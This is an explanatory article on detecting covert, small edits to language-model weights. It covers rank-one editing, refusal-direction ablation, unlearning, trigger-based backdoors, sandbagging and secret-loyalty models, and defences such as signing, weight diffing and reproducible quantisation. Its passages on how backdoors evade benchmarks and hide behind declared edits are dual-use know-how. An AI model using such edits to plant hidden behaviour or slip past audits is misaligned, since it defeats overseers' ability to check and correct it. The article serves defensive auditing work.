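# Can auditors detect small, covert edits to a model's weights?

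## What a small weight edit is and how an audit looks for one

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its weights, billions of numbers stored in matrices, determine how it continues a given text. Developers train the model by running it on a large body of text and repeatedly adjusting all the weights to improve its predictions. At intervals they save a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights at that moment. After training, they may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. This usually changes many weights slightly.

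A weight edit is more direct. Someone changes selected weights in a finished model without retraining the whole model. Researchers and developers do this openly to correct outdated facts, remove hazardous knowledge or stop a model from refusing harmless requests. An insider, meaning a person or process with legitimate access to the weights or to the pipeline that produces them, could use the same technique to try to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. In an audit for tampering, an examiner searches the model for signs of such a change, and those signs depend on how the model stores information.

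### Inside a transformer layer

Transformers, the design behind nearly all current large language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, the list holds 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model. No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each one computes a correction and adds it on, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. For a single token, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

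h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

where h⁽ˡ⁾ is the token's vector after layer l. The term a⁽ˡ⁾ comes from attention, which carries information over from earlier tokens, and m⁽ˡ⁾ comes from the feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Since the layers only add, whatever one of them writes into the stream stays there for all later layers to read, unless one of them happens to write its opposite.

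Feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. A classic block has two matrices. The first expands the token's vector into a longer list, typically four times as long according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A simple non-linear function then sets many of the entries to zero or close to it, and the second matrix returns the list to its original length. The intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input are called its activations.

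Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the feed-forward block as a store of keys and values. Each row of the first matrix is a key, which the block compares with its input. Each key has a value in the second matrix, and the block adds that value to its output in proportion to the match. To test this idea, they sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key. For example, a key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the top layer responded to passages about television shows.

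However, each layer's output is a blend of many stored values, not a single fact read from its own slot. A typical passage activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least about 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value in that layer.

### Rewriting one association

To find which parts of a model recall a fact, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual prompts about named subjects. They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored internal states from the undisturbed run to see which ones raised that probability again. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the feed-forward outputs at that token across ten consecutive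 middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

That pointed to the middle feed-forward blocks, and the group tested this by editing one. Unlike Geva and colleagues, they treat only the second matrix, W, as the memory. The key k is the whole list of activations that arrives at W, and the value is Wk, the vector that W adds to the residual stream. To change a fact about a subject, the editor needs a new matrix Ŵ that maps the subject's key k to a new value v and disturbs the other associations as little as possible.

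The formula follows from that demand. Collect the keys that W already serves as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V. Assume that training has left W as the best least-squares fit between them, so that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Now minimise the same squared error ‖ŴK − V‖² under the extra condition Ŵk = v. The standard method for such constrained problems introduces an unknown vector Λ and gives

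ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ.

Subtract the first equation from the second and write C for KKᵀ. What remains is (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, or Ŵ − W = ΛkᵀC⁻¹. The condition Ŵk = v then fixes Λ as (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k), and the whole change is

Ŵ − W = (v − Wk)kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The denominator is a single number. The numerator is a column vector, v − Wk, times a row vector, kᵀC⁻¹, which makes the change a rank-one edit. The column vector is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix gives now. C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, a table of how strongly their entries occur together. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text and named the method Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

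A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The editor wants the key k = (1, 0) to yield v = (0, 2). Since Wk = (1, 0), the gap v − Wk is (−1, 2). The row vector is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1. Multiplying the gap, written as a column, by the row vector gives the change [[−1, 0], [2, 0]], written row by row, so the new matrix is [[0, 0], [2, 1]]. It sends (1, 0) to (0, 2), as required, and still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which W left unchanged, now yields (0, 2).

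In general, any other key q receives the same shift v − Wk, scaled by (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k). For (0, 1) the scale is 0, and for (0.6, 0.8) it is 0.6. The edit therefore affects every key that overlaps with k in this sense, and the overlap depends on C. Suppose the model's usual keys tend to have both entries large together, so that C is [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The same edit requirement now gives the matrix [[0, 0.5], [2, 0]]. The scale for (0.6, 0.8), which resembles the usual keys, falls to 0.2, while the scale for (0, 1), which doesn't resemble them, changes from 0 to −0.5. This makes auditing slightly harder, because an edit built this way shifts its side effects towards inputs that ordinary text seldom produces, so tests made of ordinary text will seldom reveal them.

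In practice k is an average of the activations at the last token of the subject's name, taken over several contexts, and an optimiser searches for a v that makes the model predict the new answer. Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 deliberately false statements, one at a time. GPT-2 XL rated the false answer above the true one in nearly every case, and did the same for 96.4 percent of paraphrased prompts. On related subjects that the edits should not have affected, it preferred the right answer 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before the edits. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, a mistake it had also made before the edit.

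ROME writes one fact at a time. Later methods write many at once, and the change to a matrix is then generally a sum of as many rank-one matrices as there are facts (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*).

### Removing a direction, removing knowledge

ROME's row vector picks out an input and changes the response to it. A different kind of edit picks out an output. Let r be a vector of length one in the residual stream, and replace W with

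W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W.

W′ leaves out whatever W would have written along r. If W is the two-dimensional identity and r is (0, 1), every output keeps its first number and its second becomes zero. The change is −r(rᵀW), again a column times a row. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that in each of 13 open chat models, one such direction largely governed whether the model refused a request. They also reported suppressing refusals by applying this edit, which researchers call directional ablation, to every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

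The technique has a legitimate use in chat models, which sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill the lights in a room. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, isolated a direction for these false refusals, subtracted the part it shared with justified refusals, and removed what was left. Llama 2 7B then complied with 65.6 percent of one set of harmless but alarming prompts, up from 14.8 percent. Its compliance with harmful requests also rose, from 1.6 to 5.4 percent. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, barely changed, from 47.6 to 47.2, so an auditor who checked only that score would have had no reason to suspect an edit.

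A single direction is probably too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions computed from different groups of prompts. The direction that separates refused harmful prompts from answered harmless prompts had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.39 with the direction that separates refused harmless prompts from answered harmless prompts. Identical directions would have a similarity of 1. The first direction seems to track harmfulness more than refusal.

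Unlearning is the third legitimate purpose. Its methods usually involve some training, though of a narrow sort. In Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the developer prepares a set of texts on the hazardous subject and a set of ordinary texts, and adjusts a few layers to reduce the quantity

‖M(x_forget) − c·u‖² + β‖M(x_retain) − M₀(x_retain)‖²,

as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) writes it. M stands for the activations of the changing model at one chosen layer, and M₀ for those of the frozen original. The first term drives the activations on hazardous text towards a random direction u with strength c. The second, with weight β, holds the activations on ordinary text where they were. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the method under the name CUT, with a target direction meant to represent a novice's ignorance instead of a random one. It found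 that updating the chosen layer and the two before it was enough. The settings in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), for instance, confine RMU to layers 5, 6 and 7.

In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a close relative of RMU on Zephyr 7B, a small open model. The model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and computer security fell from 54.4 to 25.6 percent, about what random guessing would score with four choices, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.4 to 55.9. When they replaced the random direction with one linked to truthfulness, the model's truthfulness scores also rose, so an edit with one declared purpose can have another effect.

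A model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain it. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, used ROME and similar methods to delete facts from models such as GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. Given 20 guesses, they could still recover deleted answers up to 38 percent of the time from the activations of intermediate layers, and 29 percent of the time just by rephrasing the question.

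### Three meanings of "small"

A "small" edit can mean different things, namely one that changes few weights, has low rank, or has a small norm. The rank of an edit is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to it. The norm is its overall size, usually measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The second feed-forward matrix in one layer of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns. A rank-one edit can change all 58.7 million of its entries, about 0.7 percent of the model's parameters, yet 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 numbers describe the edit completely. The changes to this matrix compared next all have the same norm.

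| Change to the matrix | Weights touched | Rank | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 7.66 to one weight | 1 | 1 | 7.66 |
| Add 0.001 to every weight | 58.7 million | 1 | 7.66 |
| Add or subtract 0.001 at random, weight by weight | 58.7 million | 4,096 | 7.66 |

All three changes have the same norm, and no single entry would look odd in the second and third. But they differ greatly in how much they can affect the model. For an input vector of length one, each rank-one change can shift the output by as much as 7.66 if the input points in the right direction. The random change can shift it by at most about 0.18, because its effects mostly cancel. A low-rank edit concentrates its effect on one kind of input, which is what someone planting a narrow behaviour would want.

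The legitimate edits differ on these measures. ROME makes a rank-one change to a single matrix, and the norm of that change depends on how far the new value is from the old one. In the two-dimensional example, the change has a norm of 2.24, larger than the matrix's own norm of 1.41. Directional ablation has low rank but changes many weights. Applied throughout Llama 3 8B, it would alter about 2.9 billion weights, more than a third of the model, although anyone with the original model could specify the whole edit with the 4,096 numbers of r. Its norm is modest. If a matrix wrote with equal strength in all 4,096 directions, removing one would change the matrix by 1/64 of its own norm. RMU changes only a few layers, but its formula doesn't limit the rank of the change.

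So an auditor's claim that a check detects small edits means little unless the auditor specifies which kind of small edit. A low-rank change does not prove tampering, since LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, produces low-rank changes by design.

### What the auditor has to work with

An auditor is in the strongest position when they have both the weights under audit and a trusted original, an earlier checkpoint that they have reason to believe nobody tampered with. Subtracting the original from the audited weights gives the weight difference. If both files store their numbers in the same format, an edit of any size leaves a non-zero entry in the difference. Every legitimate change since the original does too, so the auditor has to tell the two apart. If the edit is rank-one, singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into rank-one parts ordered by size, can extract it from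 the difference.

Without the original model, the auditor has only the current weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the edited matrix as the sum of the old matrix and an update. The auditor can see this sum and the matrices that weren't edited, but not the old matrix or the update separately. The auditor can still run the model, read its activations and look for structure in the matrices that training would be unlikely to produce, though trained matrices already have a good deal of structure.

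An auditor with the least access can only send inputs and read outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are too many possible inputs for such an auditor to get a full picture of the model, and that this kind of testing is unreliable for finding failures that typical test sets miss, such as backdoors. Patil and colleagues' work on deleted facts is consistent with this, since they recovered more from the model's activations than from its answers.

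Writers on auditing call this last position black-box access. White-box access means being able to read the weights and activations, and Casper and colleagues also include the freedom to fine-tune the model. Definitions differ on what else it includes. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts checkpoints, training data and the production pipeline as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify training data, documentation and source code separately as "outside-the-box" access. An auditor with white-box access in the narrower sense could well lack a trusted original to compare the weights with, and having one matters more for detecting a covert edit than almost anything else about the auditor's access.

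The term "grey-box" has an even looser meaning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for partial access to a model's internals, such as its activations, whereas *AI Forensics* applies it to a company that has the logs and prompts of a system it deploys but none of the internals.

The developer largely decides how much access each auditor has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside parties often get only black-box access to the leading models, and that deeper access remains highly limited. A developer's own security team could normally read the weights and find earlier checkpoints, but it would be working inside the organisation that employs the suspect.

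### Three questions an audit may ask

Auditors can ask whether the model was changed, what the change does, and whether it is malicious. Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for the next.

An auditor who has a trusted original can check whether the weights have changed by comparing the two models. The answer will often be yes, for ordinary reasons, because developers fine-tune, patch and convert their models all the time. Without an original, the auditor has to make a statistical judgement, which can miss a tampered model or flag a clean one. Researchers therefore report a test's true-positive rate, the share of tampered models it flags, together with its false-positive rate, the share of clean models it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a test that flags every model catches all the tampered ones.

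The second question is which inputs make the edit change the model's behaviour. An auditor might know exactly which weights differ and still be unable to answer it. In ROME, the row vector carries information about the key and the column vector about the value, but both are lists of thousands of activations that someone has to translate back into a subject and an answer. Youssef and colleagues note that much of the earlier work avoided this difficulty by assuming a list of suspect facts to test, which a real auditor is unlikely to have.

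Malicious intent is harder still to detect. The same ROME calculation that updates a model on who is chancellor of Germany can insert any other name, and Meng and colleagues demonstrated the method on deliberately false statements. Directional ablation can likewise remove a silly refusal or a necessary one. Whether an edit is honest depends on whether someone with authority asked for it, whether its effects match its stated purpose, and whether anyone tried to conceal it. An auditor can test the match with purpose on the model itself, but even with a complete copy of the weights, they need change records, access logs and interviews to judge the other two.

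## What an insider could hide with such an edit

Since 2023, researchers have shown repeatedly that a small weight edit can plant hidden behaviour in a model. The behaviours they have planted are narrow, such as a false answer, a wrong label or a weakened refusal. It is much less clear whether an edit could give a model a broad aim that it pursues in secret. Auditors need to know what the evidence supports because searching for one planted falsehood is quite different from searching for a hidden goal.

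### False answers and wrong labels

The best-known early demonstration came from Mithril Security, a company that was developing a tool to certify where models come from. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to make GPT-J name the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J. According to the AI Incident Database, the model's page said it was for research but didn't mention the planted falsehood. Hugging Face disabled the page after the company admitted what it had done.

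Huynh and Hardouin reported that the edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1 percent. This is weaker evidence of stealth than it sounds, because ToxiGen concerns hateful statements about minorities, and a false belief about the moon landing is unlikely to change the score. Still, a site that screened uploads with ToxiGen would have let the model through.

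Anyone who asks a model about a false fact edited into it could notice the error. An insider can reduce that risk by making the edit take effect only when the input contains a trigger. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) adapted fact-editing methods so that a rare word in the input led to a chosen output, whatever the rest of the text said. Each backdoor took 15 example texts and about two minutes, and the edited models gave the chosen output in up to 100 percent of triggered cases. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on tampered examples, which worked 74 percent of the time with 15 examples and 99 percent with all 67,349. The larger set took over two hours, and both lowered the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test by at least 25 percent. The edited backdoors also survived later fine-tuning, so a company that adapts a tampered model to its own work can't rely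 on fine-tuning to remove the backdoor.

BadEdit's backdoors mostly changed which label a model outputs. MEGen, a later method from Qiu and colleagues, extended the idea to free text. When triggered, the model still does the task in the prompt but includes preset content in its answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* that models edited with either method were tested on ordinary text but not on strings that merely resemble the trigger, which might also activate an imprecise backdoor.

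Liu and colleagues tested a backdoor that made models label positive reviews as negative when a particular symbol followed the prompt. They gave DeepSeek Flash, a general-purpose language model, a plain-language description of the backdoor, and it chose which weights to change and edited them. Over 18 runs on three open models with between 0.8 and 3 billion weights, the edited models mislabelled an average of 99.2 percent of positive reviews when the symbol was present. With strings similar to the symbol, the worst increase in errors averaged 3.7 percentage points, so the backdoors responded mostly, but not only, to the exact symbol. A run cost $1.74 on average. One edit changed only 6,144 weights, or 0.0005 percent of the model.

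Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave the editing model less access, letting it read and change the target's weights but not run the target or see examples of the task. Of the five language models they tried, only GPT-6 Astra planted a working backdoor in all three targets (two image classifiers and a small Qwen language model). In a version of the Qwen model that already sorted news articles well, the backdoor sent every article containing a trigger word to the Sports category. Accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79 to 94.50 percent. The edit changed 0.02 percent of the weights, whereas fine-tuning on tampered examples for the same purpose changed 99.84 percent.

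Both 2026 experiments used small models and simple tasks. The language models chose among two or four labels, and the researchers compared the probabilities of those labels instead of letting the models write freely. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a language model could plant in a frontier system, but they suggest that an insider with write access may no longer need to understand the mathematics of editing.

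A fixed output can also do more damage than its length suggests. In Microsoft's Lazarus study, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), the output was a command for a software agent to run. The harm then depends on the agent's permissions, as The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) points out.

### Refusals that fail on cue

Directional ablation, which removes a model's refusal direction, makes the model refuse less for every user, so an auditor could notice it by asking a handful of harmful questions. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) made this effect depend on a trigger. They tested three open chat models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests whose scoring gives little credit for answers of no practical use. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful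 answer.

| Model | Original, no trigger | Edited, no trigger | Edited, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 1.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.4% | 2.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9% | 6.3% | 45.7% |

Without the trigger, the edited models behaved almost like the originals, and they kept at least 97 percent of their scores on three general tests. An auditor would hardly miss the effects of instead removing the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B outright, because the model then gave harmful answers to 82.0 percent of requests without any trigger and kept only 56 percent of its general scores.

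Earlier backdoors of this type targeted the first words of the reply, such as "Sure", but the models often drifted back to harmless advice after agreeing. With one such method, Llama 2 7B seemed to comply 42.6 percentage points more often than it delivered harmful content. Yin and colleagues reduced the gap to 13.6 points by changing the model's internal tendency to comply instead of its opening words.

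### Altered moral judgements

If edits can change a model's facts and refusals, they might also change its values. Ripa and Davies (2026) tested this in *CounterMoral* with about 1,200 edits to GPT-2 XL's moral judgements. One edit was meant to make the model say that cheating on an exam shows "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". ROME scored about 1.0 on the exact wording of the edit, meaning that the new judgement almost always became the model's top prediction. The score fell to 0.79 with the verb reworded and to 0.27 with the action reworded.

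The drop fits ROME's formula, since the edit was tied to the key of the original description, and a reworded description's key may overlap little with it. LoRA fine-tuning scored 0.86 on reworded actions, but ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer scored only 0.16, so training doesn't guarantee that a judgement will generalise. GPT-2 XL is also old and small, and a one-word verdict is a crude measure of values.

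More worryingly, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* that editing a model's response to a single moral scenario also changed its answers to many others, on tests ranging from everyday manners to hard dilemmas. The edits barely changed Llama 3 8B's scores on four general benchmarks.

The two findings may be compatible. Ripa and Davies asked whether one specific new judgement carried over to other wordings, while Huang and colleagues measured overall accuracy on moral questions. Many of those questions have only two possible verdicts, so an edit that only made the model favour one verdict could lower its accuracy without giving it a coherent new outlook. The evidence that nothing else changed also has a weakness. Huang and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B scored 99.6 percent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, before the edit. Yin and colleagues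 measured 74.6 percent for the same model, which suggests that the two groups ran or scored the test very differently.

These moral edits had no trigger, so an auditor who asked moral questions before and after the edit would see any general shift in the model's answers.

### Broader aims

Researchers have so far used fine-tuning to plant broader and more situational behaviours. *ContextBench* (2025) includes models that sandbag, or deliberately hide their ability, by answering science questions wrongly when a trigger is present. Some of its other triggers are situations instead of fixed words, such as a system log indicating that someone is auditing the model. Researchers have also fine-tuned models to have secret loyalties, so that they covertly favour a particular person or organisation.

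None of the 2026 editing studies described here goes that far. Liu and colleagues planted wrong labels, as did Wang, Lu and Li, and the Lazarus study planted a fixed command. The edit by Yin and colleagues comes closest because it changes a disposition that shapes a whole answer, but it responds to one simple trigger and pushes the model in one direction.

This limit may exist because a low-rank edit adds much the same correction whenever a certain kind of input arrives. A model with a secret aim would have to recognise opportunities in many forms and choose a suitable action each time, and a few thousand numbers seem unlikely to supply that ability from scratch. But an edit may only need to trigger abilities the model already has. Yin and colleagues made their models' existing ability to answer harmful requests available on cue, and a capable model has many other abilities, including giving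 a convincing wrong answer. Auditors therefore shouldn't rule out broader behaviour just because researchers haven't yet demonstrated it.

### Who could make the edit

All these attacks require write access to the weights, which ordinary users of a chatbot or API don't have. According to The Hacker News, people with such access include an employee, an attacker with a stolen account or access to a build pipeline, and anyone who publishes a modified model on a public hub. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, adds attackers who can reach the storage system that holds the weights, and notes that models a company builds for itself are exposed as well as those it gets from others.

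These routes differ mainly in the traces they leave for an auditor. An employee who edits a checkpoint may appear in the access logs, but an intruder with a stolen account will appear under the account owner's name. If someone tampers with the build pipeline, the company can deploy an altered model while the training team's copy remains clean, so an audit of that copy would miss the change. With a model from a public hub, the auditor may know only what the publisher chose to write about its history.

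The insider could also be an AI agent. Companies increasingly give agents broad access to their software systems, and the agent in Liu and colleagues' experiment chose and tested its edits without human help. The researchers had told it to make the edits and had built a workspace for the purpose, so the experiment isn't evidence that an agent would tamper with weights on its own initiative.

A covert change is easier to explain away in a model that has been openly edited. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, the hobbyists' term for a model whose refusals someone has removed, typically by directional ablation. Anyone who compares such a model with its original will expect to find altered matrices in many layers and compliance with harmful requests. A publisher could therefore add a second, undeclared edit, and someone checking casually would attribute all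 the changes to the declared one. Similarly, an insider at a company that regularly patches its models could slip an extra change into an approved update. In either case, the declared edit is an adequate explanation only if it accounts for the whole difference between the two models.

### The record of real cases

No publicly confirmed case is known in which an insider secretly edited a model's weights to plant a backdoor. When Microsoft published the Lazarus study in November 2026, it said it had not seen attackers use the technique. That statement covers only one method, and Microsoft cannot see most other companies' private checkpoints. A successful edit would also be hard to notice, so the lack of sightings is weaker evidence that none has happened than it would be for stolen passwords. In the case of PoisonGPT, its makers put a tampered model on a public site under a misleading name,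 but they did so as a demonstration and then announced it.

The closest public cases of insider tampering involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 users found that its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and said whoever made it had bypassed the review process.

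Both changes altered instructions, not weights. They show that someone inside a leading AI company can change a deployed model's behaviour without permission, but they were much easier to investigate than a weight edit would be. Users noticed the odd behaviour quickly because it needed no secret trigger, and the company could find the cause by reading a few lines of English. xAI responded to the May incident by publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could check them. Publishing the weights would not help in the same way, because nobody can read a hidden instruction directly from billions of numbers.

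## Checking the weights against a trusted original

A computer can tell within minutes whether two sets of weights are identical, so an auditor who has a trusted original should start by comparing the model's weights with it. If nothing else has changed, this comparison shows conclusively whether the weights were edited. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the original can be trusted and that the two models should be identical.

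### Hashes and signed manifests

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, called a digest. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. Different files can share a digest, since there are more possible files than digests, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. If an auditor records a checkpoint's digest in March and gets the same digest in June, the file hasn't changed.

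Anyone who can replace a model can usually also replace a digest stored beside it. A digital signature guards against this. The signer uses a private key to make the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that it came from that private key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a model-signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signing program hashes every file in the model, lists the files and their digests in a manifest, and signs the manifest. A recipient recomputes the digests, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. Because the signature covers the whole manifest, an intruder can't swap a file and update its digest there without invalidating the signature.

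The check covers only the files on the list. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign the weights but not the templates and settings files around them, so an attacker can change a model's behaviour without touching a signed file.

The keys need protection too, because anyone who steals a long-lived private key can sign anything with it. *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. The training system proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A transparency log then records the signature, so that a rogue insider can't secretly release a model in the company's name. This works only if someone at the company reads the log and knows which signatures to expect.

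A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed exactly these files. It is not evidence that the model was clean when it was signed. Microsoft's *Lazare, veni foras* supports signing models but warns that a signature only identifies the signer and reveals later changes.

### Subtracting one model from the other

If two digests differ, the auditor knows that something changed but not where. To locate the change, they need a full copy of the original. Model files normally store each matrix under its own name, so the auditor can compare the two models matrix by matrix and, where a pair differs, subtract one from the other.

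The small ROME example from earlier shows what auditors might see. In its first version, the difference was [[−1, 0], [2, 0]], with all the changes in the first column, which responds to the first entry of the key. In the second version, the edited matrix was [[0, 0.5], [2, 0]], and subtracting the original identity matrix gives [[−1, 0.5], [2, −1]]. Every entry has changed, so a list of changed rows and columns wouldn't help much. But the second column is −0.5 times the first, so the difference still has rank one, and an SVD would return a single non-zero part.

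Directional ablation can change dozens of matrices, but the Lazarus backdoor altered only seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last feed-forward block of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for operating a computer terminal. Each neuron in that block has one row in each of two matrices and one column in a third. Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones would therefore show at most 14 changed rows and seven changed columns, with zeros everywhere else in a model of about eight billion weights. Because this comparison would reveal the edit, *Lazare, veni foras* recommends that model hubs compare uploads with their declared base model.

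Comparing the stored weights with a trusted original detects any edit to an otherwise identical checkpoint, because an edit that changes no stored number has no effect on the model. A change too small for the file's number format rounds away, leaving the original model. A secret trigger doesn't help an insider hide the edit either, because the comparison never runs the model.

### Who controls the original

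An insider who can write to the company's archive of old checkpoints could make the same edit there, so subtracting the archived weights from the deployed ones would give zero. An insider who controls the signing key could sign the edited version. Short-lived certificates make stolen keys less useful, but someone who controls the training system doesn't need to steal a key, because the system will obtain a valid certificate for whatever model it produces.

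The insider can also edit the model before the company signs it. If the company signs only the finished model, it may sign a tampered one, and every later check will confirm that file as genuine. Signing intermediate checkpoints reduces this risk. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests binding the training data and each fine-tuning stage to signed records, and placing digests of the data in an append-only log before training starts, so that nobody can secretly change the record of what went into the model.

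Auditors can't tell whether someone covertly edited the weights during a stage of training just by comparing signed checkpoints from before and after it, because training also changes the weights.

### When quantisation changes every weight

Many people who run models on their own computers use quantised copies, which store each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of sixteen. Usually someone other than the developer makes these copies. The developer's signature on the original doesn't cover them, and a signature by whoever made the copy proves only where it came from. Subtracting the original weights from the copy's isn't enough to tell whether someone also edited the copy, because rounding changes almost every weight.

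An auditor could instead repeat the quantisation from the signed original and compare digests. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders have enough information to do this. Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, 198 contained weights. None recorded the software environment used to produce the files, so none met their standard for an exact rebuild. The source weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148.

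The missing information can be small. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. One file matched exactly when they used only the published details. Seven matched on an ordinary x86 computer after they added a compiler setting and the precision the publisher had chosen for each matrix.

The compiler setting matters because the quantisation program searches for the best scale for each block of weights. Some processors fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds the result once instead of twice. When two scales score almost equally well, this difference can make the program choose a different one and so change the stored weights. When Liu and Tsai turned the fusion off, two types of computer produced identical files in all four formats of their main test. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts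 text, rose by 0.06 percent, a change within the noise.

An auditor who can't reproduce the file exactly has to judge whether the remaining differences look like rounding or tampering. Two untampered rebuilds of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights differed in 0.22 percent of the weights. The median difference was 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same matrix. Changing a weight by one quantisation step typically moved it by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as much.

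Liu and Tsai based a test on this gap. It flagged every model in which they randomly altered at least 0.2 percent of the weights. It flagged no honest model, but they had chosen the threshold using most of those same models. Just below 0.2 percent, about two million random edits could go undetected.

A targeted edit needed far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai slightly altered the stored vector for one token, and the model then gave "hot" as the opposite of hot. Each change was too small for the test to detect. The same method changed the model's answer to a factual prompt but failed on a third prompt. An exact rebuild would have exposed all of these edits, because each one changes the digest.

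Rebuilding only a random sample of the file would save time, but it works worst for small edits. Suppose the file has N blocks, an insider has altered m of them, and the auditor rebuilds k chosen at random. The probability of catching at least one altered block is

P = 1 − (N − m choose k) / (N choose k),

where "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k blocks from N. If the insider altered one block, P is simply k/N, so a 99 percent chance of catching it requires rebuilding 99 percent of the file. With 100 altered blocks in a large file, about 4.5 percent would be enough.

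An exact match between the rebuilt and published copies shows only that nobody tampered with the weights during quantisation. Researchers have prepared full-precision models that seem normal but misbehave once quantised. A copy rebuilt from such a model would contain the same backdoor as the published one, so the two would still match.

### When the file is clean but the memory isn't

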